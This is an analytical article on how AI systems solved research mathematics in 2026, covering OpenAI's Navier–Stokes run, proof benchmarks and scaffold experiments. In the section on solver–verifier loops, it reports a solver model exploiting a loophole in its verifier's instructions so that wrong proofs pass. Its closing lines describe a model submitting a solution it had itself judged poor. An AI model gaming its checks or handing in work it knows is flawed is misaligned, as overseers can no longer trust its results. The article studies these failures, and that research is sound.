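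Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on one of the easier problems and proved that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's staff had not expected this, and they decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler proof, and switched them to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

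Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect each group's most useful findings and share them with the others. The group that solved the problem had received this kind of guidance and ran about 10,000 agents at once. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. The Euler proof had taken about 50 of those hours, so the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes lasted at most about 38. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and verifying a Lean version.

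The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin shape. It spins ever faster as it shrinks, but its total energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations grow without limit but almost cancel, so the outside force remains smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that this builds on a method from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which combines infinitely many layers of flow, none of which blows up alone, into one that does. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force could become rough. OpenAI's agents seem to have found a way to keep it smooth.

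### What people contributed after the launch

OpenAI's staff chose directions while the agents were working, so the Navier–Stokes proof is not a single-prompt solution. The staff don't appear to have supplied any mathematics. According to OpenAI, their follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results.

Much of what the staff did is easy to automate. In July, the prompt had already assigned one agent to redirect the others and pass ideas between them once each approach had developed far enough. A model did this work when there were 64 agents, but people did it, with help from Codex, when there were 10,000. Moving agents away from the other prize problems took more judgement, because someone had to recognize that the Euler proof made Navier–Stokes more promising. A model could probably have made this judgement too, but OpenAI didn't test whether one would.

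The Euler result is closer to a single-prompt solution. OpenAI mentions no intervention before the agents found it, although its account doesn't rule one out.

| Run | Agents at once | Time | Output tokens | Reported human input after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle double cover | Up to 64 | Just under 1 hour | Not disclosed | None |
| Euler equations without a force | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Not disclosed | None |
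| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours | About 130 billion | New targets, the Euler proof, a newer model, findings from other groups |

Across all the problems in the September effort, the agents sent 4.9 million messages and generated about 300 billion output tokens. Navier–Stokes accounted for 2.7 million of the messages and about 130 billion of the tokens. More than half of the tokens therefore went to other problems. OpenAI announced no solution to the five other prize problems:

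- the Riemann hypothesis;
- P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve;
- the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, about how many solutions in fractions certain cubic equations have;
- the Hodge conjecture, about which features of a geometric space come from polynomial equations;
- the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous basis for the theory behind the forces between subatomic particles.

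The groups that tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth didn't find a proof either. The official version of that question involves no outside force, so the blow-up that OpenAI's agents found doesn't settle it.

The model's failures on the other prize problems are weak evidence about what it could do, because staff took agents off those problems as soon as Navier–Stokes looked promising, possibly only two days after the launch. A different company's model resolved the Riemann hypothesis in November, with an expert guiding it.

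Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the computation cost several million dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also reports a cost in the millions. Willison calculated that all 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, though the model used had no public price because it was unreleased. OpenAI does not intend to claim the $1 million prize.

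### What a rumour is worth

The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its next major model Astra* quotes Noam Brown as saying that the ten August results included no Millennium Prize problems "(yet)". OpenAI had spent little on each problem then, but a month later it spent millions on one. OpenAI attributes the change to a much stronger model and the rumour.

A rumour that a problem has been solved is useful even if it contains no mathematics, because it affects how long people keep trying. Suppose a problem has a 10% chance of being within a model's reach, and that if it is, each run has a 20% chance of solving it. After ten failed runs, the chance that the problem is within reach drops to about 1%, and most people would give up. If a credible rumour had raised the initial chance to 90%, it would still be about 49% after the same ten failures. The rumour can therefore justify many more runs, even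 though it doesn't make each run more likely to solve a problem that is within reach.

The rumour was wrong. It came from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on the Euler equations, and they had not solved any prize problem. OpenAI's researchers spent the money because they believed someone had solved one. The July instruction to assume that a proof exists may have affected the model similarly, since nobody knew whether there was a proof.

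Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has an unpatched flaw may now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. Such rumours are human input that wouldn't appear in a log of prompts. They should matter less as computation gets cheaper, because people will need less reason to try. But someone still has to believe a problem is worth it before spending millions on a run.

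### The dispute over data and credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their results about twelve hours before OpenAI announced its own. They had wanted more time to turn a model's proofs into readable papers, but announced early because OpenAI had heard about their progress. In a statement released with the results, Buckmaster complained about OpenAI's behavior.

One complaint was about the choice of strategy. Hardly anyone besides Buckmaster, Alpöge and the two Spanish mathematicians was trying to solve the prize problem using a smooth outside force, and Buckmaster did not think a model would choose that approach within days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI says it gave its agents every official version of the problem, some of which allow a force. The agents could also have read the Spanish papers. This would explain the shared strategy without a leak, but doesn't rule one out.

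The question about training data is harder to resolve. The pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. In the passage that Willison quotes, Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer. He also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he was not accusing anyone. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It also says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

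They also disagree about credit. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority, and it recognises their priority for the Euler equations with a force. According to Willison, OpenAI also offered to let Buckmaster write the paper on its Navier–Stokes result but would not accept Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, as a co-author. Quanta Magazine found that the participants' accounts of these conversations differ.

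If the drafts influenced the model, unpublished human ideas may have contributed to the proof through training, even though no one typed them into a prompt. Searching the training data for passages from the drafts could help settle this, but only OpenAI can do that. The Euler proof without a force is better evidence of what the agents could do alone, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had not announced that result. OpenAI also points out that its proofs differ significantly from theirs.

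### Ten thousand agents in September and one in October

A month after the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI released its 372 results, most of them from a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens, which means Navier–Stokes took between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many. Even if the model had used 1 to 20 million tokens on each of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, the total would be between 4 and 80 billion, less than Navier–Stokes alone. Better models may have already made large groups of agents unnecessary, but this comparison alone does not establish that.

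But both efforts may have used much the same model. OpenAI attributes the October results to an internal frontier model and links that phrase to its Navier–Stokes announcement, though the October version may have had more training. If the two were nearly the same, most of the difference in cost must come from the problems and OpenAI's approach to them, and we can learn little from it about progress between models.

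The problems were also selected in opposite ways. OpenAI chose Navier–Stokes for its importance and kept adding agents until one group succeeded. The October average covers only the problems that produced results, each with a limit of a few hours. A problem that needed 130 billion tokens would have counted as a failure in October, along with about 3,600 others. The Navier–Stokes total seems to include the groups that were trying to prove the opposite result.

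We also don't know whether Navier–Stokes needed 10,000 agents. If the tokens were spread evenly, each agent generated about 13 million, roughly as many as an entire October solution. The run could therefore have worked like 10,000 separate attempts, one of which got lucky, or the agents could have built on one another's findings to solve a problem that no single agent would have solved alone. We can't tell which, because OpenAI has published the number of messages but not their contents.

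## Tests that allow no human help

Companies choose which of their runs to announce and how much to publish about them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) recounts a 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in which Terence Tao listed what outsiders rarely learn from such announcements: how many attempts failed, what the work cost, how much mathematicians guided it, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

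A controlled test can fill most of these gaps because the organisers set the problems in advance, forbid help during the work and publish both failures and successes. Leech and colleagues also give a total for OpenAI's October release, reporting 372 results from about 4,000 problems, but OpenAI chose those problems and ran the model itself. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes a stricter method that draws problems at random from mathematicians' conjectures, so nobody can favour the ones that suit a model.

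### First Proof in February

The First Proof project uses questions that mathematicians have answered but not yet published. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched it in February, posed ten questions from its authors' own research, each with a proof of at most five pages. The authors posted the answers encrypted and released them a week later. They wanted to know how well AI systems could answer such questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop", but considered ten questions too few for a benchmark.

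Public models solved two of the ten problems. Outside groups then spent the week building scaffolds, which solved one more. Scientific American reports that Google and OpenAI at least partially solved eight between them, but the organisers could not verify how much help either company's model had received.

Google's entry was Aletheia. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that it solved six problems without human intervention, although the experts they consulted disagreed about one of them. The team published the prompts and outputs.

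OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training. It solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts commented, and passed text between it and ChatGPT for checking. For some problems, they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI at first thought a sixth proof was correct, but changed its mind after the organisers commented on the problem.

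A week after submitting, OpenAI added an appendix of prompt patterns meant to simulate what its staff had done by hand. The Stack reports that these patterns were supposed to give similar results without human intervention, but that OpenAI had tried them on only one proof. A program can easily tell a model to retry a promising strategy, but it is harder to automate a mathematician's choice of the best attempt. A single proof can't show that the automatic version does this reliably.

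### One attempt each in June

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran every system themselves. Systems had to use publicly available models, which excluded Aletheia. Each system received all ten problems in one file and had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no further interaction. The known proofs were up to eight pages long.

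The contributors had first tried the problems on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. None of these models solved any of the ten problems the organisers selected, so the test excluded questions that a good public model could answer quickly.

Thirty specialists graded the solutions, with two or three referees per solution, and did not know which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it and saw no need to check the correction. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

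The best system, ProofCouncil, came from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that also included Liam Price, the amateur whose prompt had led to the solution to Erdős problem 1196. It mainly uses GPT-5.5 Pro, and it uses other models, including Gemini and Claude, to review and improve the answers. All four systems failed on Problem 4, a question about how much a map between four-dimensional boxes must stretch areas.

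| System | Main model | Result | Total cost | Cost of Problem 1 | Cost of Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 or 7 of 10 | $3,186 | $49 (passed) | $951 (failed) |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | Second place | $4,799 | $189 (passed) | $208 (failed) |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $13 (passed) | $10 (failed) |
| Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fourth place | $1,014 | $142 (failed) | $79 (failed) |

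The ranking comes from *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s report. The summary credits ProofCouncil with six correct answers, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the best score at six or seven. First Proof's later comparison with its third round implies seven for ProofCouncil and five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. A technical fault stopped ProofCouncil from submitting anything for Problem 6, and timeouts damaged part of the Princeton run.

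ProofCouncil spent more on Problem 4, which it failed, than on any other problem. A system that keeps reviewing and revising runs this risk, since it may spend the most where no draft is good enough. Expensive attempts can also succeed, though, as when ProofCouncil spent $712 on Problem 3 and passed.

Problem 3 concerns weighted coins whose weights add up to one. Each coin lands heads with probability *p*, and the task is to find every *p* for which the total weight of the heads is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. The contributors had proved that this holds for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a conjecture about sums of numbers. ProofCouncil missed that connection, but it proved the claim when *p* is 1 divided by a whole number, or 2 divided by a whole number of at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. Neither the contributors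 nor ProofCouncil had answered the whole question, but the referees judged ProofCouncil's work correct and new.

The time people had spent on a problem did not predict whether the systems would solve it. Larry Guth, who contributed Problem 4, had needed about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it. Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, yet one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggested that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder but were less similar to published work.

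Problem 2 supports this explanation. Richard Schwartz had already published a proof about how short a paper Möbius band can be, and he rewrote the question so that a solver could not simply apply his result. Three systems solved the new version by adapting his proof, and two of them did not cite it. Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ProofCouncil team, said that on some of the unsolved problems the models never found the clever idea that people had used, while on others they had the right approach but couldn't complete the details.

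The June results also bear on whether one call is enough. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro generated about 470,000 output tokens, including its reasoning, across all ten problems. That averages 47,000 per problem, which fits easily in a single context window. But for most problems it also read about 100,000 input tokens, far more than the short prompt contained, so it was probably using tools or making several calls.

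### Nine out of ten in October

The third round took place from 2 to 5 October with new problems, whose known proofs were up to twelve pages long. The organisers again allowed 24 hours and no human input. They also introduced negative scores for wrong answers, so that returning nothing would score better than returning a bad proof.

First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra along with other models, solved nine problems for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Astra cost about $5 per correct solution, compared with $23 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June. At least one system solved each problem. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra, but its budget would have paid for about 52 runs of Astra on every problem.

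*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores. MerLean solved four problems, three fewer than Astra alone, though First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists Astra as one of MerLean's two models. Anthropic's Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, answered only five problems and got three right. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none and cost about $2,000.

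The same paper describes a later rerun of the October problems with another harness, Ansatz, which worked offline and also scored nine. A second language model graded that run by comparing the results with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs. A system can state the right theorem but prove it badly, so this score is weaker evidence than ProofCouncil's.

With only ten problems per round, a small change in score, such as the rise from five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to seven for Astra, could easily be luck. A system with a constant 60% chance on each problem would score five or fewer 37% of the time and seven or more 38% of the time. The rise from two to seven since February is harder to attribute to luck. If public models had kept a constant 45% chance on each problem throughout, a score of two or lower followed by one of seven or higher would happen only about 1% of the time. The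 rounds used different problems, but the organisers allowed longer proofs in later rounds, which should, if anything, have made the test harder.

Unlike open problems, First Proof problems are known to have short solutions, so a system that has failed for ten hours still has good reason to continue. The rumour that led OpenAI to spend millions on the Navier–Stokes equations was a similar hint, but an unreliable one.

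### Grading 700 Erdős problems

Grading answers to open problems can easily take more work than prompting for them, as Feng and colleagues found when they ran Aletheia on 700 problems in Bloom's database. Aletheia's checking component approved candidate solutions to 212 of them. Human graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of those solutions and found 137 fundamentally wrong. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant.

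The graders then checked whether those 13 solutions were new. Eight of the problems already had solutions in the literature that the database had missed, which left five apparently new solutions, or 0.7% of the original 700. Mathematicians therefore had to judge about 40 candidate proofs for each new result.

Nobody guided Aletheia during the run, so its five new solutions support the weakest version of the forecast. But an approved proof for one of these problems had about a 6% chance of correctly answering the intended question.

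### Epoch AI's open problems

Epoch AI reduces the grading work by choosing open problems whose solutions a program can check. Its collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has a separate program, called a verifier, for each problem. A verifier can test a proposed construction even though nobody knows a solution beforehand. Epoch reports that it sells access to the verifiers and that OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A company with a verifier can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes, so a success outside Epoch's own test is weak evidence of how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

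The first of these problems to be solved was about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Epoch rates it "moderately interesting". According to the website Garry's List, GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the collection when Epoch first evaluated the model. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price later got the same model to solve the hypergraph problem, and that Geby Jaff obtained another solution shortly afterwards. The problem's contributor said that the solution removed an inefficiency in his own construction, and he planned to publish it.

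Epoch then finished a standard scaffold and ran other models on the problem, four times each. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports two correct solutions each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and one from Claude Opus 4.6. These five successes in twelve runs, without a person guiding the model, suggest that whatever Barreto and Price contributed was not essential. Knuth's cycles and the Riemann hypothesis lack this kind of rerun.

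Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a scaffold with a web search tool, a Python tool, a command line and a budget of one million output tokens per run. If the scaffold already had web search when Epoch ran the hypergraph problem, and the first solution was online by then, a model could have looked it up. The scaffold also summarises the conversation when the context window fills, so a success within the budget may have taken more than one call to the model.

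A newer collection, FrontierMath Erdős, needs no special verifier because a system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Bloom selected its 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open on his site in August 2026. He and Epoch's Adamczewski tested five models with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

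If Astra used its whole budget on every problem, each solution cost $10,200. This is within the rough range of $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution, including failed attempts, for OpenAI's October release. The score is also low because Bloom could choose only problems that AI had not already solved, and companies had been trying Erdős problems for months. Burnham reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* Bloom's estimate that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August. The 68 problems are therefore harder for AI than a random sample of important Erdős problems from a year earlier would have been.

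### Physics calculations with definite answers

In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physics. It got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3. A world expert would typically need a day or less for each calculation. The graders at first marked several of the model's answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

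These tasks come from real research, but the person who wrote each question has already specified what to calculate and knows that existing methods lead to an answer. The model doesn't have to decide whether a claim is true, invent a definition or judge whether to continue with a failed approach, as it might with an open problem. A final answer is also much easier to grade than a proof, though a wrong derivation can occasionally produce the right formula.

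At this accuracy, one prompt is already enough for a single calculation of this kind, but a long project would still need checks. If each calculation succeeds 98% of the time and depends on the one before it, a chain of 35 has only about an even chance of being entirely correct.

### How fast the scores are rising

The tests in the table differ in how they keep solutions out of training data. First Proof and TheoPhysEval used problems whose solutions were known but had been kept off the internet. Other tests use open problems, and *OEIS Open* (2026) points out that their solutions can't leak before someone finds them. Neither method prevents a model from using a closely related published argument, as the three systems did with Schwartz's proof.

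| Test | Difficulty | Main contamination risk | Grading | Result without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, October | Known proof of up to 12 pages | Similar published proofs | Blind review by specialists | 9 of 10; Astra alone 7 |
| Aletheia's Erdős sweep | Mixed, with many neglected problems | Forgotten solutions in the literature | Human graders and a literature search | 13 of 700, about 5 of them new |
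| FrontierMath hypergraph problem | Open, "moderately interesting" | Solution published before the reruns | A program, then a mathematician | 5 of 12 runs |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Open, chosen for interest and difficulty | Partial results in the literature | Lean | 2 of 68 |
| TheoPhysEval | About a day or less for an expert | Similar published calculations | Final answer | 49 of 50 |

Progress has been fastest on problems with short solutions that people already know. In eight months, public models went from solving two First Proof problems to solving seven, and between June and October the cost of a correct solution fell by more than three quarters. ProofCouncil solved nine out of ten, which leaves little room for improvement at this level. The organisers plan another round in January 2027 and may need harder problems to tell the best systems apart.

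Solving an important open problem in a single attempt is still uncommon. The same model, Astra, scored 3% on the Erdős collection and 70% in First Proof within about a month, so the difference must come mostly from the problems, the budgets and the requirement to write the proof in Lean. One prompt now usually works for a question that a specialist could settle in a few weeks, but the same model will probably fail on a famous conjecture.

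The Erdős collection may be the better measure of change, because Epoch can give the same 68 problems to every new model, whereas First Proof has to find new ones each time. But once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training. Epoch would then have to drop that problem or report separately on the problems that were still open when each model finished training.

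## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone in the October round of First Proof, but it also consulted other models and cost about 52 times as much. To measure what a scaffold contributes, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change only the software around it. If models are learning to do what their scaffolds do for them, as Brown and McAteer expect, a given scaffold should help each new model less than it helped the previous one.

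### Olympiad proofs

MathArena, an academic project that tests models on mathematics, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions and chose the one it rated best. The chosen solutions earned 31.6% of the marks. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) got the same model to solve five of the six problems without tools.

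The pipeline first prompts the model for a rigorous solution, then prompts it to review and improve its answer. In a separate call, a verifier lists errors and gaps but doesn't fix them. The solver revises the proof in response, and the loop repeats. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times, and starts again if serious errors persist.

Part of this pipeline made up for a limit on how long the model could reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and Huang and Yang saw it use nearly all of them on the first attempt. The second step gave it another 32,768. The full pipeline could make thousands of calls for one problem, so the comparison with MathArena's score is not at equal compute.

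| Model | Contest | Score without the scaffold | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | IMO 2025 | 31.6% (best of 32) | 85.7% |
| Grok-4 | IMO 2025 | 21.4% (best of 32) | 85.7% |
| GPT-5 | IMO 2025 | 38.1% (best of 32) | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | International Mathematics Competition 2025, for university students | 57.7% | 94.5% |
| SU-01 | IMO 2025 | 50% | 83% |
| SU-01 | USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 36% | 83% |
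| GPT-5.5 | USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 98.2% | Not tested |

SU-01 is a model trained for olympiad proofs. Its developers' paper, *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), compares its direct answers with those it gives with much more test-time compute.

The last row comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), by the team that runs MathArena. GPT-5.5 earned nearly full marks without a refinement pipeline. A year earlier, the best model available before the 2025 contest scored just under 5% on it. Larger reasoning budgets can't explain all of this progress, because Claude Opus 4.6 could write 128,000 tokens and still earned only 47%.

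By the summer of 2026, the strongest models could get full marks on the IMO without a specialised scaffold. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) records full marks for Claude Fable 5 on that year's IMO when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming agent. So a specialised scaffold was decisive at this level for about a year, though SU-01 shows that weaker models could still benefit from one.

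### When solver and grader accept the same wrong proof

In Huang and Yang's pipeline, the solver and the verifier are the same network. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a loop can go wrong. The verifier flags a step, the solver rewrites it, and the verifier checks it again. After enough rounds, the solver has removed everything the verifier would flag, but the proof may still be wrong. The paper calls this a cognitive well because more refinement won't get the solver out of it.

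An earlier evaluation tested the pipeline on 30 hard olympiad-style problems. It produced solutions to 28 of them that its own verifier passed five times, but most of those solutions were completely wrong, and the pipeline scored only 24%. Five passes are weak evidence that a solution is correct if the verifier has the same blind spot each time.

Dang and colleagues found that the failure came partly from the verifier's instructions, which contained a logical loophole that the solver had exploited and that better wording could close. It is also unclear how often the failure occurs. In their own single run, the pipeline accepted solutions to only 15 of the problems, and an automatic grader marked 14 of those solutions correct. But that grader had been more generous to the pipeline than human experts were.

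A later system, a version of Nvidia's Nemotron, had a similar problem. The official graders at the 2026 IMO gave it 30 of 42 marks, one above the gold-medal cutoff. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) attributes one of its errors to "a shared blind spot in model-based verification" rather than to random mistakes by the system's own verifier.

Dang and colleagues' remedy is to separate doubtful claims from the proof that makes them look plausible. When progress stalls, their pipeline picks a lemma that the proof depends on, strips away the surrounding argument, and asks fresh solvers to prove the lemma and, separately, its negation. If a solver proves the negation, the pipeline tells the main solver to abandon the approach. As a related precaution, OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture kept most of the agents unaware of the favoured approach.

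With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the new pipeline more than doubled the older one's score from expert graders and cost about $41 per problem instead of $371. The verifier and the instructions also changed, so this comparison doesn't show that the lemma step caused the improvement. To isolate that step, Dang and colleagues removed it and gave the reduced pipeline the same token budget as the full one. On one problem, the full pipeline earned full marks, while the reduced version's verifier gave six marks out of seven to a completely incorrect proof. But they ran this test only on problems that the full pipeline had already solved using at least one such lemma, which favours the full version.

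### Programming and other computer work

Most of the other experiments use programming tasks, which a program can grade. *Just a wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records scores and costs for models in more than one scaffold. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran open-source programming agents on tasks in a computer terminal. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's own scaffolds with two commercial ones. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that the earlier studies mostly lacked.

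| Study | Models | Tasks | Scaffolds | Effect on success | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 18 | Eight benchmarks in programming, science and web use | One general scaffold against mostly specialised ones | Usually positive, but varies by model | Up to about 100 times at equal accuracy |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 50 terminal tasks, one run each | Goose, OpenCode, OpenHands | 0 to 8 points | Up to about 40 times the tokens per solved task |
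| METR | 2 | METR's suite of timed tasks | Claude Code against ReAct, Codex against Triframe | No significant difference in time horizon | Same token budget for each model |
| Liu and Han | 7 | 45 hard programming tasks for all models and 447 others for four of them | Claude Code, OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent | Mostly within 5 points where they had enough tasks to tell | From under 10% to 4 times |

Liu and Han's reruns show that chance can easily look like a scaffold effect. In the median comparison on the hard tasks, changing the scaffold altered 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold, while changing the model altered 26%. On the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash showed almost no difference between two scaffolds in the first run but a significant 3.4-point difference in another.

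They also found that a simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, did about as well as Claude Code, a full commercial product. Mini-SWE-agent gives a model one tool, a command line, and about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. Claude Code gives it many more tools and about 16,600 tokens of instructions and descriptions. Averaged over four models on the larger set, Claude Code led by 0.2 percentage points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2). Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 of the 45 hard tasks in each of the three scaffolds.

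Some combinations of model and scaffold did make a difference. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B seems to come partly from a limit on the length of each response. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response hit this limit, but OpenCode didn't.

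By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that, after they accounted for price and the difficulty of each benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in scores than the choice of model did. One scaffold that let models debug their own scientific programs helped nearly all of them. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, a specialised research scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

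Much of the disagreement comes from which scaffolds were compared. Gundlach and colleagues measured most scaffolds against a single general one, in which the model does everything, including web searches, by writing Python. Most of the alternatives were built for a particular benchmark and may not work as well elsewhere. Liu and Han compared mature products that all do roughly the same job. Some of the leaderboard's models, such as o3 and GPT-5, were also more than a year older than the newest in Liu and Han's test. Absorption could explain part of the difference, but so could general scaffolds becoming better and more alike.

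### Why costs differ more than scores

In Vats and Golev's experiment, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task with one model, and OpenCode used 1.15 million. OpenCode took only slightly more turns, so most of the difference came from the amount of text sent with each turn. An agent usually resends its whole history whenever it calls the model. All the pass rates were between 38% and 50%. With 50 tasks and one run each, most of the differences between them could be due to chance.

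The bill would probably differ by much less than a factor of 40. The scaffolds may count tokens differently, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Liu and Han found that nearly all their input tokens qualified for this discount. One provider charged about 29% of the full price for them and another only 3%.

A scaffold that starts with longer instructions can use fewer tokens overall. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent sent the least text at the start but used the most tokens in total, taking 141 steps per task compared with 104 for Claude Code. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost about three times as much as OpenCode per solved task. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

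These savings matter for open problems even if they don't raise the success rate of a single attempt, because a scaffold that does the same work for a third of the price allows three times as many attempts on the same budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance normally falls about tenfold each year, so their hundredfold difference would equal two years of falling prices. The hundredfold difference describes the most extreme cases, though, and Liu and Han's results suggest that someone who already uses a good general scaffold will save far less.

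### Scaffolds that hold a model back

Several of the largest effects come from scaffolds that prevented a model from doing what it already could. McAteer cites a benchmark in which the same models scored between 52.4% and 76.2% depending on the scaffold, and concludes that half the agent is the harness. Liu and Han describe another comparison with a spread of 27.4 points, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Such a spread reflects both the quality of the scaffolds and how well they were connected to the benchmark.

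MathArena made a similar mistake with a set of programming puzzles. In September 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues set a limit of 20 tool calls per problem, which was generous at the time, but some later models kept reaching it. When the team raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%.

According to McAteer, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarise its history. Neither change contains a strategy for the games. The model could already use its earlier reasoning, but the original setup discarded it.

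In the stronger version of the forecast, nobody needs to build a scaffold for a particular problem. These results suggest that a plain loop is often enough if it doesn't impose needless limits. But someone testing a model in a poor setup could wrongly conclude that it needs a specialised scaffold or can't do the task at all.

### One agent or several

METR's comparison of Triframe and Codex is close to a test of several agents against one. Before every action in Triframe, one subagent suggests a strategy, several others propose actions in parallel, and a further group rates the proposals. Codex is mostly a single loop. METR gave GPT-5 a budget of 16 million tokens in each scaffold. Codex came out ahead in 14.5% of repeated resamples of the results, which favors Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

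With Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared its simplest scaffold, ReAct, with Claude Code, which lets the model start subagents at any time. Claude Code did better in 50.7% of the resamples. METR then quadrupled Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

Commercial scaffolds may have had a disadvantage in these tests because their developers designed them for people who check in often. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, even though there was no user to respond. Claude Code had other difficulties, such as a run in which Opus 4.5 identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway.

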